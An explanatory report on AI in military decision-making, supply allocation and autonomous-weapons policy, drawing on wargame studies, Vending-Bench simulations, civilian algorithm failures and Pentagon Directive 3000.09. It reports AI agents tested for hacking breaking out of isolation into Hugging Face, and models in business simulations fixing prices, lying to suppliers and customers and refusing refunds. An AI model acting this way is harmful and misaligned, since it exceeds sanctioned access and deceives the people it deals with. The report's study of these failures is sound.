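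A commander would have little use for this explanation, because a strike does the same damage whether the model that recommended it drew on a novel or reasoned from first principles. People also learn how to behave in a crisis partly from stories, and an officer's decisions are still real when they do.

The charge is stronger as a doubt about whether the results carry over, because if dramatic prompts produce dramatic answers, a model that reads dry situation reports may behave quite differently. Jensen and colleagues tested something close to this by adding sentences that said the state's survival was at stake and raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The share of nuclear threats and strikes rose significantly for three of the eight models, by 8.3 percentage points at most. Drama had some effect, but much less than a theory of pure imitation would predict. The effect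 could be larger for a model that has played an embattled leader for 20 turns than for one that answers a single question.

### Agents told what they may touch

Restricted tasks avoid much of this argument, because the agent acts on computer systems and observers can check what it did. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were supposed to be isolated, so a safeguard failed while people were relying on it. This is more worrying than misbehaviour after testers have deliberately turned a safeguard off.

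The agents had a legitimate task but used forbidden means to pursue it, breaking into a real company's systems. Colonel Hamilton's drone scenario, by contrast, was hypothetical.

Repeated trials can estimate how often an agent takes unsanctioned actions, which the incident, as a single event, cannot. Suppose testers give an agent the same restricted task 100 times and record 20 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. That is 10% of runs, but with so few cases the true rate under the same conditions could plausibly be from 5% to 18%. If the 20 actions had been scattered at random, they would have occurred in about 18 different runs. This clustering would suggest that an agent that has taken one unsanctioned action is more likely to take another in the same run. Stopping the agent after the first unsanctioned action in each run would have prevented 10 of them.

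Completion rates alone can't show whether one model is less obedient than another, because they depend on both how often a model attempts a forbidden action and how often it succeeds. Suppose an older model completes a forbidden attack in 5% of runs and a newer one in 25%. The newer model may be less obedient, or it may try equally often and succeed more. Counting attempts would separate the two explanations. The difference hardly matters to the target's owner, but it matters to engineers because a disobedient model needs different training, while a more capable one needs stronger barriers around it.

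### From test to headquarters

These results matter for defence because armed forces are adopting the same kind of software. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents for commanders. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that companies and armed forces are already building, testing or selling language-model agents that combine intelligence and help manage battles. It points to the use of language models in the war with Iran, and to a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic that brought some of this to light. It also argues that use is likely to grow because these agents can take a general instruction, break it into tasks and keep collecting information until they reach the goal, which is much of what a headquarters staff does.

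That way of working is useful because the agent decides which steps to take, so it might also take one its commander would have forbidden. Staff shortages could give the agent more access. Kempkey and colleagues suggest that in long wars, governments with worn-out institutions may give AI systems intelligence and coordination work that people used to do. They add that the risk could shrink or even reverse if the systems assisted people instead of replacing them.

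*WARBENCH* (2026) reports that evaluations of language models for military planning rely mostly on traditional measures of tactical success. A planning tool can score well on these evaluations without anyone having checked whether it would propose shelling a hospital. The paper also warns that a model tuned to maximise enemy casualties or captured ground could repeat the errors of attrition warfare.

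The percentages above may not apply to a military headquarters, because the Pentagon's agents may run on different models and will have different tools. An agent that can only read reports and draft summaries cannot break into anything, however it behaves in a hacking test. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were being tested on hacking, so they had the tools and the opportunity to do it. Instructions will also differ, and an order that lists the forbidden systems may work better than a general request to stay within scope.

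Safeguards could be stricter or looser in military use. An army can keep its agents on a closed network and require approval before each action that affects anything outside it. But companies design some safeguards to block work on hacking or weapons, which an army may want done, so military users are more likely than ordinary customers to ask companies to remove them. In that one respect, a test with such safeguards switched off may be closer to military use than to the public product.

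*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) states that no method yet exists for verifying whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. Testing can estimate an upper limit on the rate of breaches, but it requires many trials that resemble real use. If an agent oversteps in 1% of runs, there is a 37% chance that 100 runs will include no breach. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 runs without a breach. They would have to test the complete system, with the tools, instructions and safeguards it will have in service, and repeat the tests whenever the model changed.

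## Supply and allocation systems that served the wrong goal

Armed forces were automating supply long before anyone tested language models as staff officers. Maintenance software compares a part's age, sensor readings and repair history with those of parts that have failed to predict when mechanics should replace it. Other programs reorder stock and plan convoy routes. Automated delivery is newer. Between 2011 and 2014 the US Marine Corps used two unmanned K-MAX helicopters to carry about 2,000 tonnes of cargo in Afghanistan, and it has since bought small drones that lift about 70 kilograms. Ukrainian units use robots to carry ammunition forward and wounded soldiers back, though people still steer most of the robots by remote control. On 1 October 2026 the US Army ordered the creation of autonomous units for several jobs, including sustainment (supply and repair). It also wants to speed up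 work on autonomous resupply boats and field them by fiscal year 2028, according to National Law Review.

No publicly documented case shows a military logistics system causing serious moral harm on its own. This is only weak evidence that such harm hasn't occurred, because a late delivery is unlikely to prompt a board of inquiry. The best-documented military failure involves software that grounded aircraft fit to fly. The closest evidence of allocation systems hurting people comes from civilian cases.

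### Aircraft grounded by bad records

The F-35 fighter depends on the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS) for maintenance, spare parts, mission planning and training. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the system in *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020). GAO later testified that personnel at all five sites its auditors visited had said that electronic records of parts were often incorrect, corrupt or missing. ALIS then signalled that an aircraft should stay grounded, even when mechanics knew they had fitted the part correctly.

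Users at one site reported between zero and 400 problems with records each week over six months in 2019, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Not every problem grounded an aircraft. Crews at one base estimated they spent 5,000 to 10,000 hours a year tracking by hand what ALIS should have captured automatically, according to Bloomberg's *F-35’s $17 Billion Diagnostic System Rife With Flaws, GAO Says*. That is roughly the work of three to five full-time people.

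Grounding an aircraft when a part's record is missing is a sensible rule in peacetime, because the part might be worn out and keeping the jet parked endangers nobody. In war, troops may be waiting for that jet. One commander said that in wartime his squadron would accept the risk and fly anyway. His judgement would probably be right most of the time, but a habit of ignoring alerts is also dangerous. If two of the 400 alerts in a week concern unsafe parts, a squadron that ignores every alert will fly with both of those parts.

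ALIS also misses real faults. *F-35 Lightning II*, a report by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), describes pilots having to reset an aircraft's mission systems in flight, which could have severe consequences in combat. ALIS cannot log these resets automatically, and pilots have often failed to report them, so the fleet's reliability figures look better than they should.

The Pentagon began upgrading ALIS in January 2020 and calls its successor the Operational Data Integrated Network, or ODIN. It is unclear how new ODIN is. GAO describes it as an upgraded ALIS under another name, while DOT&E calls it a replacement but expects it to run software carried over from ALIS. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin to handle logistics and mission planning software for F-35* (2026) describes ODIN as faster, smaller and more secure. The article reports a $47.6 million order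 that includes moving from ALIS to ODIN, so the change was still under way in February 2026.

In April 2026 the Pentagon showed auditors that it now measures how ODIN affects the fleet, including the share of time aircraft can fly. In 2014 GAO had first recommended measuring the performance of ALIS. The Pentagon can use the new process to find out whether ODIN works, but the process does not establish that wrongful groundings have become rarer.

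GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) found that the fleet's mission capable rate, the share of time an aircraft can perform at least one of its missions, fell from 67% in fiscal year 2021 to 44% in 2025. Software is only part of the cause. Defense News' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026) also lists shortages of spare parts, maintenance problems and heavy reliance on contractors. The Pentagon wants a rate of 80% by 2030 but expects readiness to get worse before it improves.

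ALIS wasted time and kept aircraft on the ground, but the people it inconvenienced could see its mistakes because the aircraft were in front of them. Civilian allocation systems have made errors that were much harder to see.

### Vaccines, taxis and hospital care

In December 2020 Stanford Medicine, a Californian hospital group, had about 5,000 doses of COVID-19 vaccine to vaccinate a first round of staff. The list for those doses included only seven of its more than 1,300 residents, the doctors in training who do much of the bedside work (ProPublica, *Only Seven of Stanford's First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents*, 2020).

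*This Is the Stanford Vaccine Algorithm That Left Out Frontline Doctors* (Guo and Hao, 2020), published in MIT Technology Review, describes the scoring formula. It was a short set of rules with no machine learning. Staff got more points the older they were, and a bonus if they were over 65 or under 25. They got further points based on the infection rate in their job and department. Most residents were between 25 and 65, so they got no age bonus. They also rotated between departments, so they missed the points for belonging to a fixed department.

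The formula did not count contact with infected patients, although everyone involved would have agreed that people who treat them should go near the front of the line. As a result, a senior doctor who had worked from home since March could outrank a resident on a COVID ward. An administrator told protesters that ethicists and infectious-disease experts had worked on the formula for weeks.

The residents noticed the error as soon as they learned who was on the list. They protested in the lobby on 18 December, and Stanford's leaders apologised and promised a new plan the same day. According to the residents' letter, the leaders had learned of the error three days earlier and released the list anyway. If that is true, people were supervising the allocation and knew it was wrong, but did not act until the residents protested.

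Uber's pricing software failed in a different way. It worked as intended, but people found the result repugnant. The software raises fares when ride requests outnumber available drivers. Higher fares bring out more drivers and lead some passengers to wait. On 15 December 2014, a gunman took hostages in a café in central Sydney. As people nearby tried to leave, requests jumped and fares rose to about four times the normal level, with a minimum of A$100.

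Uber's Sydney office at first defended the fare increase as a way to attract drivers. Attracting drivers was a real benefit, because people needed available cars as well as low fares. But Uber could have paid drivers extra instead of charging people who were fleeing. The same day, after a public outcry, it offered refunds and free rides out of the area. It later apologised for not stopping the increase at once.

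Uber's pricing system in Sydney had no ban on charging people more because they were in danger. Uber had already agreed with New York's attorney general in July 2014 to cap fares during emergencies, and it had announced a similar policy for the rest of the United States.

An American health-care algorithm did harm for much longer before outsiders noticed. Hospitals used it to find patients with complex needs who would benefit from extra care, such as a dedicated nurse and more appointments. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital between 2013 and 2015.

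The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. The algorithm therefore gave them lower scores than equally sick white patients. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Removing this gap would have raised the Black share of automatically qualifying patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

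The algorithm did not use race as an input and predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so a test against its specification would have found nothing wrong. It still violated the unwritten limit that equally sick people should have an equal chance of help. Doctors also had a say in who joined the programme, but they corrected only a small part of the bias, because they see one patient at a time and the bias appears only when someone compares thousands.

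The researchers found the bias because they had medical records as well as scores. They worked with the manufacturer to make the system predict a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84% in a national data set. The correction was technically easy once the problem was known, but about six years passed between the earliest data in the study and its publication.

### Prices that nobody agreed to fix

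People chose the rules in these three systems, but software that learns by trial and error can also find harmful rules that nobody chose. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had simple pricing algorithms compete in a simulated market. Each algorithm took the previous round's prices as input, set a new price, and used the resulting profit to update its estimate of how well that choice pays. The algorithms could not communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate.

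The researchers measured the outcome by comparing the average profit, π, with the profit under ordinary competition, π_c, and the profit if both firms acted as a single monopoly, π_m:

**Δ = (π − π_c) / (π_m − π_c)**

On a profit scale where full competition is 0 and a perfect cartel is 1, two competing algorithms typically reached 0.7 to 0.9. If each firm would earn 20 under full competition and 30 in a perfect cartel, that range means each earned about 27 to 29, with customers paying the extra.

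High prices alone could have meant that the algorithms had failed to learn to compete, so the researchers forced one of them to cut its price. The other cut its price too, which made the first cut unprofitable, and both then returned to roughly their old prices over several rounds. The algorithms had learned from profits alone to punish a price cut the way a cartel punishes a member that undercuts the others.

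The algorithms needed about 850,000 rounds to settle down, which would take more than 2,300 years if they set one price a day. A company could train them in a simulation first, but the simulation would have to resemble the real market. The effect also weakened with more competitors. Δ fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four, which is still well above the competitive level.

### Shops run by language models

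Language models don't need hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn what a price agreement is, because their training already covers it. But their first well-known attempt at running a shop failed because the model charged too little. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Anthropic worked with Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run businesses. According to Willison's *Project Vend*, the prompt told Claudius to generate profits and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Staff still talked it into discounts, and it sold tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

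For a later phase, Anthropic used newer models and added an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, to stop the giveaways. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic notes that Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. An AI supervisor like this can miss the same errors as the system it checks, just as three officers who read the same outdated file can all make the same mistake.

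The agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law forbids it. Claudius also offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. People caught both mistakes, and Claudius had to check with a person before every purchase. Anthropic thinks many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful. One of the most effective changes was a procedure that made Claudius check prices and delivery times before it promised anything.

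Real shops provide evidence that simulations cannot, but they are small. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports seven vending machines, more than 500 human users and total sales of just over $14,000. Most of the evidence on dishonest trading therefore comes from simulations.

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and deals with complaints. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and deliveries can arrive late. According to the prompt, the model will be "judged solely on your bank account balance". In an Arena version, several models run machines in the same place and can email one another.

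Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that three early 2026 models, Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, formed price cartels and lied to customers about paying refunds. Opus 4.8 only fixed prices, and did so less often. In one run it considered whether this was collusion, then reasoned that "price coordination via messaging is allowed in this sim". It treated the lack of a written ban as permission, and unwritten limits don't restrain a system that reasons this way.

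Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in nine of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with four of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Fable 5 also dealt with its competitors much more, so it had more opportunities to collude.

Cartels among models can be as unstable as those among people. In an Arena game described by Inc. Russia, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks below $2.15 a bottle. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, so it also cut its price to $2.14. Sol then complained to the simulated management and demanded a penalty for Opus. Management accepted complaints throughout the games but never intervened, so the models had no effective supervision. Across the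 games, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol broke two, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 broke one.

The newest results, in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), came out on 24 September 2026. The balances below are averages from games without competitors, while the conduct comes from both kinds of game:

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct that Andon Labs reports |
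|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds |

None of the three newest models colluded, and Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. But all three deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid its old supplier by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the old one had charged those lower amounts. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up, so the count excludes honest memory errors.

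The model with the highest balance never lied, so misconduct was not necessary for success. Opus 5.5 had a lower balance, but this does not show that honesty towards competitors costs money, because the games that produced that balance had no competitors. The prompt rewarded the same thing for every model, so the differences in conduct must come largely from how companies trained them, and buyers may be able to choose a more honest model. However, GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had caught lying to suppliers, so an army that had tested its predecessor could not have assumed that the upgrade would behave the same way.

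The models knew they were in a simulation. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, replies that people can usually tell a game from real life, but nobody has shown that AI models can. The company's researchers accept that the test provides individual observations more than a firm ranking of which model to trust. Success in the simulation is also weak evidence of success in real business. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models start real companies, and five of the companies on display had made 11 sales between them and lost about $1,000.

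### Four stages and a delay

Military supplies usually pass through several depots, so an error at one can grow as it passes to the next. Researchers study this with the Beer Game, a management exercise from the 1960s. Every week, a retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory each decide how much to order or produce. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and shipments typically take two weeks. Each player pays for unsold stock and for orders it cannot fill on time.

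Small changes in demand become larger further up the supply chain, a pattern called the bullwhip effect. Suppose customers who always bought 100 cases now buy 110, and each company builds a reserve by ordering the amount it was just asked for plus the increase over the usual 100. The retailer orders 120, the wholesaler 140 and the distributor 180. The factory follows the same rule and makes 260, raising production by 160% in response to a 10% rise in customer demand.

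AI agents reproduce this pattern. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) found clear amplification in teams of identical agents, even when demand was transparent, although their orders varied much less than people's. Sharing information reduced the effect for most groups. *AIM-Bench* (2025), which tests language models as inventory managers, measures the effect as the ratio of demand variability between neighbouring stages. It also tracks how often stock runs out, which would matter most to a field hospital.

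*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared AI teams with more than 100 students who had played the game at Georgia Tech. The best AI set-up cut average costs by up to 80%. The students were not supply managers, but the researchers cite earlier work in which managers did about as well as students.

They then ran the same 25-week game 30 times for each of three models, with identical customer demand:

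| Model, without added safeguards | Average cost | Cost of the worst run | Standard deviation as share of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |

GPT-5 mini's average cost was 33% below the students', which puts the students' average at about 5,900. The model's worst run therefore cost nearly 50% more than an average student team's. A commander who saw only the averages would choose the software and would not learn about the bad runs until one happened during a campaign.

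Long and colleagues call this instability "agent bullwhip". They measure it by comparing how much the order at one stage varies between identical runs with how much the order at the stage below it varies:

**Ψ = Var(order at stage k) / Var(order at stage k − 1)**

A value above 1 means that inconsistency increases up the chain. If Ψ were 4 at each of the three steps from retailer to factory, the variance would grow 64-fold and the typical spread of orders eightfold. Inconsistency also grew over time, because an odd order in week 3 leaves the wrong stock in week 5, which leads to another odd order.

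Orders stayed unstable even when the researchers asked the model for 10 and then 100 answers per decision and used the most common one. They conclude that the cause is a poor ordering policy rather than random noise, since the models overreact to unfilled orders and fail to account for stock already on its way. The most effective remedy was further training on the costs of the whole supply chain.

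A simple spending limit also helped. When agents could not order more than their budget allowed, costs fell by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. But two other models, Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528, broke basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases, so an army should enforce limits outside the model instead of writing them in the prompt.

### From shops to the front

The mechanism behind these failures applies to war better than the numbers do. A formula that omits contact with patients or treats cost as a measure of need has the same fault as the pallet software that left a hospital with nothing. A fuel forecast based on past consumption also has this fault, because it underestimates the needs of a unit that has gone short, much as the health-care scores underestimated the needs of patients with poor access to care.

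Commercial settings can be deadly in a military depot even if nobody touches the code. For stock that somebody refills once per period, inventory theory recommends holding enough to meet demand in a share p of periods, where

**p = b / (b + h)**

Here b is the cost of being one unit short and h is the cost of having one left over. In the classic Beer Game, a missing case costs twice as much as a spare one. At that ratio the rule covers demand in two-thirds of periods, so a hospital restocked daily would run short of blood one day in three, even with the software working as designed. If a shortage is 999 times as bad as a surplus, the hospital should run short one day in 1,000. Someone has to enter that ratio, which amounts to a judgement about what a patient's life is worth compared with a spoiled bag of blood.

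The spending limit that worked in the Beer Game is riskier in war. It stops panic buying, but it would also block a brigade's unusually large order during a surprise attack. For supplies that people die without, guaranteeing minimum deliveries is safer than capping orders, though a minimum for every unit uses up stock that one unit may need urgently.

Price-fixing has no close military equivalent because units don't usually buy supplies from each other. The lies to suppliers are more relevant, because an agent that invents a competing quote to get cheaper soda might also invent an emergency to get its unit more trucks if it is scored only on that unit's deliveries. Real units already exaggerate their needs when supplies are rationed, and management scholars list this as one cause of the bullwhip effect. Nobody has shown that military agents would do the same, but an army could test this with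 little effort by having several agents compete for one depot's stock and comparing their requests with what their units actually need.

People are not a reliable alternative either. The students did worse than the AI teams on average, Stanford's leaders reportedly released a list they knew was flawed, and doctors barely corrected the health-care scores. Keeping software out of supply decisions would leave many of these errors in place and slow deliveries.

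Problems were corrected fastest where the people harmed could see what had happened and make themselves heard. Stanford's residents worked in the same building as the people who had approved the formula, and Sydney's passengers saw the fare on their phones. Patients could not compare their scores with anyone else's, and their problem lasted for years. Soldiers at a besieged outpost are in a position closer to that of the patients. They know that the insulin has not come, but they cannot see whether the depot has none or the software has sent it elsewhere, and jamming may stop them from asking.

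Armies have an advantage over hospitals here, because every unit has a commander whose job includes demanding supplies and who outranks the depot clerk. Automation weakens that advantage if requests go into a queue instead of to a clerk. To preserve the advantage, an army could treat a missing report as a warning instead of as zero demand, show each unit what the software has allocated to its neighbours, and give an officer near the front the authority to divert a convoy. Showing allocations is risky, because an enemy who captured one terminal would learn where everyone's ammunition was.

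## National rules on human judgement over weapons

Under US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, senior Pentagon officials generally must approve a drone that picks its own targets before the military can field it. The directive covers autonomous weapons, so it does not require this approval for software that decides which field hospital gets blood.

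Governments word their rules so differently that the rules are easier to compare when applied to one example. In it, an army sends an attack drone towards a road behind enemy lines. The drone has no radio link, either because jamming cut it or because nobody installed one. Its software finds a truck, and the drone dives at it. A rule would have prevented this attack if it required the army not to launch the drone or to stop it from attacking the truck.

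### What the American directive demands

The directive's central requirement is that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it never defines "appropriate". A 2018 US government white paper explained that the right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. People can also exercise judgement without steering the weapon. A commander who checks that civilians have left the road, limits the flight to 20 minutes and launches the drone may have exercised enough judgement, even though she never saw the truck.

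Some flexibility in the rules is sensible, because an air-defence gun that must fire within four seconds leaves no time for the checks that suit a planned bombing raid. But that flexibility also means outsiders have no standard for showing that a weapon fails to comply.

Paul Scharre led the group that drafted the 2012 version, according to CNAS (2023). He later warned that a faulty autonomous weapon could keep firing until its magazine was empty. The current text addresses that kind of failure more concretely. Tests must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works against an enemy who adapts, and that it completes its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot do so, it must break off the attack or ask an operator.

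A drone without a link cannot receive an operator's input, so it would have to break off the attack. The directive lists "communications degradation" among the causes of failure but has no separate rule for a lost link. An engineer could therefore comply by confining the drone to two kilometres of road for 20 minutes and having it ditch in a field afterwards, even though its software would still choose the truck within those limits.

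One of the Pentagon's AI principles, which the directive incorporates, is harder to satisfy. It calls for "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior", but nobody can deactivate a drone that has no receiver. The timer that enforces the 20-minute limit would not respond if a school bus turned onto the road, though a programme manager might argue that the limit satisfies the principle.

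The directive also requires testing after a weapon enters service. When engineers change the software, they must check that the weapon's safety features still work, and the Pentagon's test office can order further tests for any new operating state. These tests partly address the concern that a weapon that keeps learning in the field will come to behave differently from the version testers certified, although frequent retesting would be hard during a war.

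Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. This does not require the lowest possible risk, and the directive gives no number for what is acceptable. Patriot's two wrongful shots in Iraq could therefore count as acceptable or unacceptable, depending on whether officials compared them with the number of sorties or the number of engagements.

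### Who has to approve a weapon

Three officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the head of research at the first stage and the head of acquisition at the second. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, and that engineers can correct unintended behaviour quickly.

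Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review:

| Weapon | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| Missile that homes in on a ship its crew selected | No, because it is semi-autonomous |
| Ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while an operator watches | No, because it defends a crewed ship against objects |
| Supervised gun that protects a deployed robot boat from incoming drones | No, because it defends a vessel against objects |
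| Device that stops vehicle engines without destroying anything or harming anyone | No, because its force is non-lethal and non-kinetic |
| Supervised gun that selects and fires at people | Yes |
| Drone that hunts for trucks without a link | Yes |

The drone on the road fits none of the exemptions. Adding a pilot would not make it exempt if the software took over target selection whenever the link failed, because the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons covers only those with no autonomous mode. Commanders need specific approval to modify an exempt weapon in the field so that it falls outside its exemption.

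The officials can still approve the drone, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". Congress now requires the Pentagon to tell it about any waiver and to report each year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

It is hard to judge how much the review restrains anyone. Human Rights Watch cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service report, which found that "no weapon system is known to have gone through" it. When asked about this in January 2023, a Pentagon official said he could not comment on individual weapons. It may be that no programme had proposed a weapon that needed review, that the reviews were secret, or that programme managers had classed their weapons as exempt.

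The directive would therefore not have stopped the drone on the road, but it would have required senior officials to approve the drone first. That requirement at least narrows the responsibility gap, because someone above the commander would have accepted the risk.

### Why supply software falls outside

The directive covers only weapons and armed platforms, so it excludes supply systems. The 2012 version described its purpose as covering "manned and unmanned platforms", while the 2023 version specifies armed ones, a difference CNAS calls slight. The resupply boats the US Army wants to field by 2028 would need no senior review under this directive unless they carried weapons. If the Army put a machine gun on one, the directive would govern how the gun engages targets but would do little to regulate which unit gets the cargo.

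The Pentagon's AI principles are worded more broadly and apply to the department's "AI capabilities" in general. They call for explicit uses, testing and a way to switch systems off. An AI program that allocates blood should meet them. But the directive's reviewers and test requirements apply only to weapons, so the principles alone would not make anyone ask whether the program's objective had left out a besieged outpost.

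The directive applies less clearly to targeting software. It covers a weapon's own functions for identifying and prioritising targets, but a separate program such as Maven, which combines intelligence for strike planners, may not count as a weapon system. If the directive is read narrowly, the Pentagon could let such a program fill a target list for officers without the senior review it requires for the drone.

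### Changes to American policy in 2026

In January 2026 the Pentagon issued a memo on AI strategy. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), the memo "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate human judgement and put rapid adoption of AI first. But a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV in June described the requirement as current policy, as did Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) in July. The accounts may differ because a memo can leave out a requirement without repealing it. The requirement probably survived, though the memo's emphasis on speed may affect how strictly officials apply it.

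The same Bloomberg report revealed that in April the Pentagon had approved, without announcing it, new doctrine on how staff should choose targets. A new chapter says that a person currently initiates each action, and describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This would move the human from "in the loop" to "on the loop". The chapter also says that the speed of future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

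Those sentences describe a possible future and do not authorise any weapon. The document also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, says AI raises "serious moral and legal dilemmas", and holds commanders responsible whatever tools they use. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". The second claim can be true only if "AI technologies" excludes older automatic defences such as Phalanx, which select targets without AI in the modern sense.

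The doctrine would not have stopped the drone on the road. Humans cannot monitor a drone that has no communications link, so it would belong with the "completely autonomous systems" that, according to the doctrine, the military may need.

A presidential memorandum in June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The deadline fell between 30 August and 28 September, depending on the memorandum's exact date. In early December 2026, the 2023 version still appeared to be the latest public one. Officials may have missed the deadline or finished a revision without releasing it, as they did with the targeting doctrine. The law requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, so Congress may find out before the public does.

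Congress is considering stricter rules. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law. According to the Arms Control Association, the bill would also require autonomous weapons to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or end an attack, send adequate monitoring data to the people in control, and keep records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon would have to keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

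If this draft became law in that form, it would come closer than the directive to stopping the drone. No one can supervise a drone built without a radio, or intervene once it is launched. A drone whose radio is jammed is harder to classify, because its designers did provide a way to intervene. Its classification would depend on whether "fail-safe" meant breaking off when the link fails.

The central record of near misses could fill a serious gap left by accident investigations, but a drone that explodes on impact may destroy its log. The draft also relies on the Pentagon's test office to check these weapons, even though the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The committee supports autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

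### A new command and faster reviews

On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to supply drones and robots to the whole military. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* describes it as part of a shift from expensive conventional weapons to cheaper autonomous ones. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for an initial capability. The Pentagon is due to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January.

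Vincent writes that the command needs authorisation from Congress, whereas National Law Review says the president can create it under existing law and must then notify Congress within 60 days. Either way, the special budget and buying powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation. The memo says he can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act.

Creating a command does not change the rules on human judgement. Directive 3000.09 requires testing "regardless of the acquisition pathway", so the command could not avoid testing by buying weapons through a faster process. However, the mission statement in the memo is about building unmanned systems quickly, cheaply and in large numbers, so the command would have reasons to ask for more waivers and quicker approvals.

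The Pentagon has already sped up approvals for weapons that shoot down drones. A memo this autumn told lawyers to generally finish reviewing these weapons within 10 days of receiving the information they need, according to *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, The St Kitts Nevis Observer's reprint of the Pentagon's announcement. ("Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) Vincent (2026), *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported that Hegseth had issued a "corrected copy" of the guidance by 10 November.

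Officials must also treat delay as an operational risk. An official who refuses a request to use such a weapon must record the reasons and send them to a central task force, and an applicant who has waited 30 days for an answer notifies Hegseth's office. The announcement includes no such requirement to explain approvals, which makes approval the easier choice for a hesitant official.

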